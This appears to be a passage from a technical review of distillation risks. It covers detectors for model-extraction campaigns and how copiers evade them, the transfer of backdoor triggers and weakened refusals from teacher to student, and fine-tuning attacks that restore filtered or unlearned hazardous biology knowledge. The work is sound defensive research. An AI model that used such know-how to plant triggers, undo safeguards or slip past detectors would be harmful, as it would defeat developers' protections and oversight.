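The first looks for unusual patterns in the prompts. A single distillation prompt may look harmless, but thousands of similar ones don't resemble ordinary traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare a batch of 1,500 incoming prompts, $X$, with a batch of past ordinary ones, $Y$. Their measure is called maximum mean discrepancy:

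$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The function $k$ is high for two prompts with similar meanings, and the bars denote averages over pairs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average similarity is 0.2 within ordinary traffic, 0.6 within a distillation batch and 0.15 between the two. The distillation batch then scores $0.6 + 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.5$, while two ordinary batches would score about $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0$. The service sets its alarm threshold by comparing ordinary batches with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

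Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of copying prompts and ordinary prompts. The detector caught every batch made up entirely of copying prompts, 93.7% of batches with a tenth copying prompts, and 59.0% of batches with a twentieth. It raised a false alarm on 0.3% of ordinary batches. The defence leaves answers unchanged, so its main burden is investigating those alarms. At an assumed 150 million requests a day, a service would have 100,000 batches and about 300 false alarms daily.

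Real campaigns may be harder to catch than the ones in these tests. Anthropic describes one network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, and this kind of dilution weakens the detector. The ordinary traffic used for comparison also has to be free of copying prompts. When Liu and colleagues made 5% of it copying prompts, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. A service that has failed to notice a campaign for months could have such prompts in its comparison traffic.

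However, evading the detector can make the copy less accurate. On one task, choosing less conspicuous prompts reduced detection from 84% to 70% when the copiers' prompts were 5% of the traffic, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

### Altering the randomness of answers

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so two people who ask the same question get different answers. Someone copying the model through many accounts benefits from this variety. Diao and colleagues' defence makes answers to different accounts depend on the same random choices.

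The service sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random choices used to generate the answer. If 100 accounts each ask their first question about fractions, their answers are all based on the same random choices and tend to be alike. A customer with one account gets different random choices each time, and each answer has the same probability as it would without the defence.

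In the simplest version, which ignores what the prompts say, $K$ accounts that each make $T$ requests receive only $T$ different answers instead of $KT$. The error from learning on a limited sample typically shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, so it would be $\sqrt{K}$ times larger, or 10 times larger with 100 accounts. The effect is weaker when the accounts ask about many different subjects.

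| Test and copier's starting model | Gain with ordinary answers | Gain with the defence | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 points | 19.1 points | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 49.5 | 36.4 | 26% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 | 8.9 | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 26.5 | 21.4 | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 8.5 | 44% |

The copiers still kept more than half of the gain in every case. The experiment favoured the defence, because the prompts were ten phrasings of each question, which the service could easily group. A copier with a broader range of questions would probably lose less of the gain. Customers with one account lose nothing in principle, but Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who legitimately run large evaluations from several accounts would get less varied answers. The service also has to store the counts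 and sort every prompt.

### Planting answers that waste queries

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) try to make copiers waste their queries on true but useless facts. For medicine, they prepared 1,500 linked entries on subjects such as obsolete theories of disease. When a session looks suspicious, such as when it contains a long run of requests for definitions, the service adds a sentence to its answer mentioning one of these subjects. A copier that builds new questions from terms in earlier answers then asks about that subject, and the reply leads it to more like it.

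Dai and Dong's copier started from Llama-3.1-8B and had 500 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Averaged over five tests in medicine, finance and law, the defence lowered the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8%. None of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered the defence, so they measured no loss for legitimate users. In the same comparison, distorting the service's answers lowered agreement by only 1.4 points and reduced accuracy for ordinary users by 2.1%.

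The finding of no harm to legitimate users comes from exam-style questions, and real customers may behave less predictably. Dai and Dong also simulated heavy legitimate users, and 95% of these users' suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6. Any user whose score crosses the threshold gets an irrelevant sentence in the answer.

The defence works best against copiers that choose each question based on the previous answer, and has almost no effect on a copier with a fixed list of prompts. When the copier spread its 500 queries over 20 sessions, the reduction in agreement on medical questions shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1 (standard deviation 1.4), so the defence may have had no effect. Large campaigns already spread their work over thousands of accounts, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect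 defences.

The copiers tested in all three studies had no special link to the target, such as a student extracted from a device. A company that owns both the student and the teacher should repeat at least the traffic test with prompts selected using the student. A copier who selects prompts this way might send fewer of them and go unnoticed for longer, or might concentrate on the same few difficult subjects and be easier to detect.

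## Checking what a student reveals about its teacher

An extracted student may be useless for copying its teacher's skills but still reveal something about the teacher, such as a confidential passage from the teacher's training text or a habit that the teacher's owner hasn't made public. The company that owns both models can check for this by comparing them directly and by training control models. A thief has only the student and can usually infer less than these comparisons show.

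### Design details and the teacher's weights

A model file has to include the tokenizer and the number and size of the model's layers, because nobody could run the model without them. These details only hint at what the teacher is like. The tokenizer is the best clue, because the plain form of probability matching requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary. If a student has the same unusual vocabulary as one company's large models, one of those models may have been its teacher.

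A shared tokenizer is weak evidence that one model taught another, because developers reuse published tokenizers. A different tokenizer doesn't rule a teacher out either, because a student that learns from text can use any tokenizer. Even matching a teacher's probabilities doesn't require the same tokenizer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) matched probabilities between models from different families by using only the tokens that have the same ID in both tokenizers.

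Nobody can recover a teacher's weights from a student that learned only from the teacher's outputs. The student's file is far too small to hold them. For example, a student with 3 billion 2-bit weights has less than 0.04% as many bits as a teacher with a trillion 16-bit weights. Even a much larger student wouldn't determine the teacher's weights, because many sets of weights give identical outputs. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. The exception is a student that started as a pruned copy of a larger model, because its file may still contain weights close to that model's.

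An online service can leak more about a teacher's design than a student does. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack based on how a model computes its logits, which is by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix. If the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the logits can vary in only 2,000 independent ways, so an attacker who collects enough of them can calculate the length of the list, known as the hidden dimension. For under $20 in queries, the attack recovered that matrix, in an equivalent form, for two older OpenAI models and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The same calculation on a student's logits gives only the student's hidden dimension, whichever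 teacher it imitated.

### Records in the teacher's training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can expose sensitive information even if the model never repeats the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, for example, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

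Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested whether distillation prevents this. Their students never trained on the teacher's private examples and learned only from its predictions on other examples. To test for one private photograph, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained many imitation teachers, half with the photograph and half without it, and distilled a student from each.
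2. They recorded the score that each of these students gave the photograph's correct label, and fitted one bell curve to each half.
3. They compared the heights of the two curves at the real student's score, $s$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{with}}(s)}{p_{\text{without}}(s)}$$

Suppose the scores average 5 with the photograph and 3 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the real student's score is 4.8. Then $\Lambda$ is about 5. If the photograph had a 50% chance of being in the training set before the test, that chance is now 83%. If only one candidate in 1,000 was in the training set, the chance after the test is only 0.5%.

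Distillation made the attack less accurate on average, but it hardly protected some examples. For 5% of the images in one standard set, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points.

The leak occurs because training on a private example changes the teacher's predictions on other inputs. In one case, Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a private image of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, from predictions on ten other images alone. Only two of the ten showed birds. Most of the others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot made the teacher rate them as slightly more bird-like. The student then learned those ratings.

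A stolen student could be an easier target than its teacher for someone seeking the teacher's private data. A thief can read every logit of the student, while the teacher's service may return only text. In theory, though, the student can't reveal more about that data than the teacher can, because everything it has learned about the data came through the teacher.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to train the imitation models. The attack normally used 100 of them, which was feasible because the image classifier took under 15 seconds to train. An attacker could not train 100 imitations of a teacher like Gemini. The results show that distillation doesn't guarantee privacy, but the only language model in the study had four layers, so they can't establish a leakage rate for phone models.

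### Memorised text

Language models can also recite passages from their training text. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how often students do this. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages. One was a student that learned to match the teacher's probabilities, and the other was a control trained without the teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with two other model families.

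| Model family | Memorised by the student | Memorised by the control | Memorised by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

In every family, the student memorised less than the control. Some passages that the teacher predicted confidently were too hard for a small model. Distillation let the student stay uncertain about them, while ordinary training pushed the control to predict the exact next word.

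The more relevant figure is how much the student memorised because of the teacher. In the Pythia experiment, the teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the control hadn't. The student memorised 18 of them, or 0.9%. A second student, trained on text the teacher generated, memorised 50, or 2.6%. Borkar and colleagues produced that text by giving the teacher the opening of each passage and having it continue, so any passage the teacher reproduced became part of the second student's training data.

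These rates may not apply to confidential text that only the teacher saw. The first student trained on the same passages as the teacher, and the second trained on continuations of those passages' openings. A teacher answering unrelated questions would reproduce a private document less often, so I expect less of it would reach the student, but this experiment didn't measure that. Borkar and colleagues cite a 2025 study of machine translation in which students typically did inherit their teacher's memorised text.

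Even a low rate can matter, because 0.07% of a million passages is about 700, and one confidential passage may be enough to cause harm. However, the test supplies the opening of each passage, which an outsider may not know. The developer can also remove risky passages before distillation. Borkar and colleagues could predict almost perfectly which passages the student would memorise, using only how predictable each passage was to the teacher and how well the passage compressed. When they removed the 706 passages the Pythia student had memorised and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised four.

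### How a trait can pass through unrelated text

A student can pick up a teacher's habits from text that doesn't mention them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love cats. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
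3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. This copy is the student.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. It often names cats far more than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect between models that had started from different weights. A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that fine-tuning, rather than an instruction, gave the teacher its trait by moving the original weights a small distance $\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the original model's outputs on the number task respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If training reduces the square of that difference, the student's first step is

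$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. The step can't point away from $\Delta$, and it points partly along $\Delta$ whenever the teacher's numbers have changed at all. Moving along $\Delta$ also tends to bring the love of cats with it. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix in place of $J^{\top}$, so nothing forces its step to line up with the teacher's change.

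*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests that the links between animals and numbers are accidents of a model's weights, which only a close copy would share. In support of this, adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared made the effect 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with adapters and found that the effect weakened when the adapters were too small or too large, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong one in the 8-billion-parameter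 version.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that the effect requires neither adapters nor shared starting weights. They produced it while fine-tuning all the weights of a small Pythia model, and ran thousands of tests on pairs of models that differed in various ways. The table covers students trained on the teacher's number lists. A run counts as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than every control did.

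| How teacher and student differed | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

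A shared start therefore makes a large difference when students learn from text, though it isn't essential. The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, so the typical gain between unrelated models is smaller still. But one pair with different initial weights and order gained 61.1 points, so a reviewer can't assume that every unrelated pair is safe.

When students learned from probabilities, sharing the teacher's starting point gave no consistent advantage. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this happened because a teacher that prefers bears gives animal words a higher probability even where the text is about something else. Removing animal names from the training calculation sharply reduced the effect. Filtering only the text would have missed this route.

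These experiments used small models and harmless preferences, and many of the Pythia students became worse at predicting ordinary text. Outsiders also rarely know whether a shipped student and its teacher share starting weights. Apple has said that its 2026 models shared an initial foundation, for instance, but that doesn't establish whether the same is true of Gemini.

### How much of a teacher's behaviour reaches the student

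König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured a more worrying trait. They weakened the refusals of two teachers by different amounts and had each teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Then they trained students, which started as copies of the original models, on those answers. Their transfer ratio is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rise in the student's unsafe answers}}{\text{rise in the teacher's unsafe answers}}$$

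The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful test prompts that each model answered unsafely. The rise in a student's score is relative to a control student that learned from the unaltered teacher.

| Change to the teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| Mild | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
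| Moderate | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Strong | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Strongest | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

Someone who has only the student can't work out the teacher's score, because very different teachers can produce students with the same score. Two students each answered 25% of the harmful prompts, but one's teacher answered 59% and the other's answered 94%. The ratios are also imprecise because there were only 100 test prompts, and König and colleagues tested only students that began as copies of their teachers.

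In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested students from other model families. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals.

In the test, each model ran an operation and had to choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer action in 56.3% of cases and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%, a gap of 31.4 points. The gap was 27.7 points between students based on Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 points between students based on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Roughly three-quarters or more of the difference between the teachers had passed to the students through correct answers to unrelated questions.

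About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of this difference. At these tokens, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones. Leaving them out of training reduced the difference to 19.6 points for the Qwen students and 9.5 for the Granite students, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce it consistently.

The effect didn't extend to refusing harmful requests, where tests showed no consistent difference between the two teachers' students. Teachers based on a Mistral model also had a weaker and less regular influence. An outsider who sees a cautious student can't tell whether its teacher, its base model or later training made it cautious. Tang and Yen could tell only because they had trained matching students from different teachers.

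### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a word or phrase that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise wouldn't. In their study of contaminated teachers, Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. They then distilled students on general instructions to which they hadn't deliberately added the trigger, and measured how often the trigger made each student refuse. The trigger that transferred best combined several common words.

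| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's logits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 1.1% | 57.5% |

This probably happened because some of the trigger's words appeared separately in the instructions. These words may have slightly raised the teacher's probability of refusing, too little to change its written answers but enough to show in its logits. When the students learned from logits on number lists instead, the trigger worked only 5% of the time on average.

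A student learns much more of the teacher's response to a trigger from text if the trigger appears in the training prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a rare string into 150 of 3,000 prompts. When the string came at the end of a request, a small Qwen student refused 62% of the time after learning from the teacher's text alone and 95% after learning from its text and logits. A control trained on the same prompts with no teacher refused about 10% of the time.

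The Llama and Gemma controls, however, learned the trigger from the 150 examples alone and refused 87% to 93% of the time. A trigger in a student therefore doesn't prove that the teacher had one, because the student may have learned it from the training prompts.

The student's version of a trigger may also differ from the teacher's. Sumit and colleagues found that their Gemma teachers responded to the trigger string anywhere in a request, while students trained with it at the end of requests responded only when it appeared there. Some Qwen teachers refused after almost any unfamiliar two-letter ending, but their students did so less than half the time. A developer who knows of a trigger in the teacher should test the student with it in several positions, and with similar strings that should have no effect.

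### Mistakes that both models make

An outsider can use shared mistakes to infer where the teacher is likely to fail. Mason-Williams and colleagues found, by comparison with a control, that students often copy a teacher's errors more than its correct answers. As an invented example, suppose that on questions the teacher gets wrong, the student gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the control 35%. On questions the teacher gets right, the student agrees 92% of the time and the control 90%. Distillation has then added 15 percentage points of agreement on errors and 2 on correct answers.

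In their small models, this imbalance grew as training relied more on the teacher, and could also grow with the student's capacity. When they planted a specific error in one teacher, distillation copied it to the student. Raising the temperature made the student resemble the teacher less overall.

Inputs that get past a model's safeguards sometimes also work on a larger related model, and distillation makes this more likely, according to a 2025 study by Angell and colleagues. Mansurov and colleagues, who cite the study, don't say how often this happens. But a student will also fail in many ways that its teacher doesn't. Wang cites tests of code models in which attacks reduced students' performance by up to 285% more than their teachers'.

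### Identifying the teacher

An outsider could try to identify a student's teacher by comparing its mistakes, habits and memorised passages with those of several large models. None of the experiments above measured how often this would identify the right teacher, and their results suggest several things that could confuse the comparison.

Models from the same family resemble one another even if neither taught the other. In Borkar and colleagues' study, the Pythia teacher had memorised about 80% of the passages that the smaller control model memorised, although the control was not distilled from it. Models from different families memorised entirely different passages after training on the same text. Overlap in memorised passages may therefore be better evidence of a model's family than of its teacher.

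When Tang and Yen had another model rewrite the teacher's answers, the teacher's influence survived, but the rewriting model could add its own habits, making it harder to tell which came from the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that students may pick up both the teacher's trait and a related one. A student that names another company's model when asked who made it may have learned to do so from web text rather than from that model.

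Even a fairly accurate test could identify the wrong model as the teacher. Suppose it detects the true teacher 90% of the time and wrongly flags any other model 5% of the time. With 20 candidates, 19 of which are not the teacher, the chance of at least one false match is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%, if the errors are independent. Anyone relying on such a test should first try it on students whose teachers are known and on models trained without a teacher.

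Correctly matching a product like Apple's to its teacher might reveal little, since Apple has already named Gemini, but identifying the exact Gemini model would reveal more.

### A checklist, from the strongest evidence to the weakest

1. Compare the student's behaviour with the teacher's and a control's, especially on traits the company wouldn't want to pass on. Several controlled studies of language models show that traits transfer, sometimes between families.
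2. Test the student for every trigger known to exist in the teacher. The evidence is strong for small models that learn from logits, and for text when the trigger is in the prompts.
3. Search for confidential passages using their opening words. If the developer is still training the teacher, it can add unique invented strings to the private data and later test the student for them. Experiments show that little memorised text passes on, but not that none does.
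4. Run the student's failures on the teacher and count how many they share beyond what a control shares. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models.
5. List what the tokenizer and layer sizes disclose. They describe the student exactly but are only hints about the teacher.
6. If the teacher's identity is confidential, test whether outsiders can pick it out from a set of plausible candidates. The studies above give no accuracy rate to rely on.
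7. Check the training records for any weights that came from a larger model. If there are none, the student's file can't reveal the teacher's weights.

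## Choosing what to remove and checking that it stays removed

A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a student can try to remove it by changing the student's initial training text, the teacher's answers, the teacher itself or the finished student. It can also leave the skill in place and train the student to refuse. Acting later usually takes less work, but it leaves more of the skill in the model file for an attacker to recover.

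| Method | How it works | Main cost | Main side effect | What an attacker with the weights can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the pretraining text | The student never sees the hazardous material | Little computing, but a student that has already trained must train again | Some harmless text on neighbouring subjects goes too | Whatever slipped past the filter |
| Filter the teacher's prompts and answers | The teacher never demonstrates the skill | Small, because there is much less text to check | Weaker answers on neighbouring subjects | Anything the student learned in pretraining |
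| Unlearn the teacher, then distil | A new student copies a teacher that no longer shows the skill | Small if the developer already plans a full distillation | The student inherits any damage to the teacher | Little, if the student started from random weights |
| Unlearn the student | Further training disrupts the skill | Small | Damage to related skills | Often most of the skill, after brief fine-tuning |
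| Train the student to refuse | The student learns to decline certain requests | Small | Some refusals of harmless requests | All of it |

Before choosing what to remove, the developer needs to know where the student got the skill. If the student had it before distillation, filtering the teacher's answers won't remove it. If the skill appears only after distillation, and a control trained without the teacher lacks it, the developer can go back to the version saved before distillation and repeat the distillation with filtered answers.

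When the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, the developer has to filter the text of the answers and also leave the relevant tokens out of the training calculation, as Tang and colleagues did with animal names.

A company that distils someone else's model can filter the answers it receives, but it can't make the teacher unlearn anything without the owner's help.

### Filtering the pretraining text

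O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it.

The filter uses a list of key terms that a large language model drew up from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A keyword search of the training text kept every document that contained fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of them. The strict version of the filter discards the rest. The milder version adds a second stage, in which a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled documents checks the rest and restores those it classifies as harmless.

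Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the text took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

The table shows the results for each combination of filters. The "final phase" is the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructional and specialist text. The general knowledge score is the average of four tests, including MMLU.

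| Filter in main training | Filter in final phase | WMDP biology, robust questions | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

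Every filtered model scored within 2 points of guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were visible, the filtered models kept 50% to 65% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, even on the questions that are hard to guess from the options. So the filters removed most of what the model could recall but left some of what helped it recognise a right answer.

Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, which includes some biology, fell by at most 1.8 points. The average score rose in three of the four cases, but nearly all of the largest rise came from a single test of predicting a passage's last word, so that rise isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

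The unfiltered model also had fairly little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, well below the score of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model. A current phone model may have more.

### What happened when the researchers attacked the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training throughout. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

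One safeguard they compared was circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble the model's internal activity whenever it processes hazardous text. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, while fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles left their biology scores unchanged. This matters for a phone model because even a harmless adaptation could bring back a skill that circuit breaking had only suppressed.

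The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which an individual could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they were deliberately kept fairly harmless.

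The tests with paper abstracts showed that filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract. A developer can therefore use filtering to argue that the facts aren't in the file, but not that the student would be useless to someone who has the documents.

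O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology in place of the filtered text. This often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions, possibly because even wrong biology helped it recognise plausible answers. They had no compelling evidence that adding false biology improved on filtering alone.

### Later results on filtering

Two 2026 studies found similar effects in other subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* covers models that work with protein sequences rather than English. It reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect grew with model size, from 35 million to 3 billion parameters.

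In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article on indoor farming that mentions salmonella could lose a few words and keep the rest. Their best version replaced each medical token with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict it.

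The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. For the same loss of medical skill, token filtering also reduced biology skill less than document filtering did, though it still reduced it slightly. For a phone model that has to answer ordinary health questions, this precision could be worth the extra work of labelling tokens.

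*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and added a new method. This method filters out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it *worse* at predicting the most strongly medical of those documents. The table shows the results for the largest model. A rise in loss means that the model gave the correct answers a lower probability than an unfiltered model did.

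| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Rise in loss on biology questions | Medical fine-tuning needed to catch up with the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

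The unlearning method in the third row is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject in a random direction and is designed to leave the rest unchanged. This model had the lowest medical score before the attack, yet it caught up with less than a tenth of the fine-tuning that the suppressed model needed. A low score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the capability.

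The results in the last column also weaken the case for filtering. Attackers undid every method, and they needed only 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel, to undo document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had resisted roughly 3,000 times as many. Training a model of this size on even 2.09 million tokens would take about a minute on one modern data-centre processor, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

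The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests were different. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical research papers as well as the unfiltered model. A model can get better at that by picking up the papers' vocabulary and layout, without learning enough to answer questions. The unfiltered model had also learned its medicine from educational web pages, so training the filtered models on research papers gave them an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models answered questions, and their models were nearly seven times larger. No experiment has separated these explanations, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how much retraining it would take to restore the removed knowledge in a filtered phone model.

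### Filtering and refusals

Filtering a subject out of a student's training data may not stop the student from learning to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

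Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxic content didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost any text, because neither requires precise facts, while scientific knowledge comes from few documents.

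Refusal training is still worth doing for these behaviours and for ordinary users, but the tests on Llama 3 showed that it gives no protection once someone has the weights.

### Why a new student forgets better than an old model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model that behaves as if it lacks a skill really lacks it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone as the ideal case. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a randomly initialized one, to copy the English-only model's probabilities.

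Both students came to behave almost exactly like the English-only model. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the new student was about as slow as the English-only model. The same happened with multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

This happens because training on outputs can hide a skill without removing the weights that support it. The bilingual model still had weights suited to Korean, and a little fine-tuning was enough to make it use them again. The new student never had such weights, and nothing in the teacher's outputs trained it to develop them.

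A developer won't normally have an ideal teacher that never learned the skill. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the skill in a trained model, then distilled that model into a new student. The student relearned the skill much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The training text still contained Korean, but the student learned only from the teacher's useless predictions about it.

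The quality of the teacher's unlearning affects how resistant the distilled student is. On arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that teacher was less resistant.

This matters for on-device models because Apple's recipes differ from the plain distillation that Lee and colleagues tested. A student that begins as a pruned copy of a larger model, as Apple's did in 2024, starts with weights that may already contain the skill. A student that also trains on the true next token learns directly from any hazardous text in its training data, and one that distils only near the end of training, as Apple's did in 2025, learns most of what it knows directly from text. In all three cases, unlearning the skill in the teacher would probably help much less than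 it did in the experiments, and the developer would have to filter the text as well.

### Trading computation for resistance

Training a new student from scratch is expensive if the developer wasn't already planning to. Lee and colleagues' cheaper alternative, called UNDO, partly damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs it by distillation. Each weight $\theta$ becomes

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

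where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to remove, and $\beta$ sets how much noise to add. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.212$.

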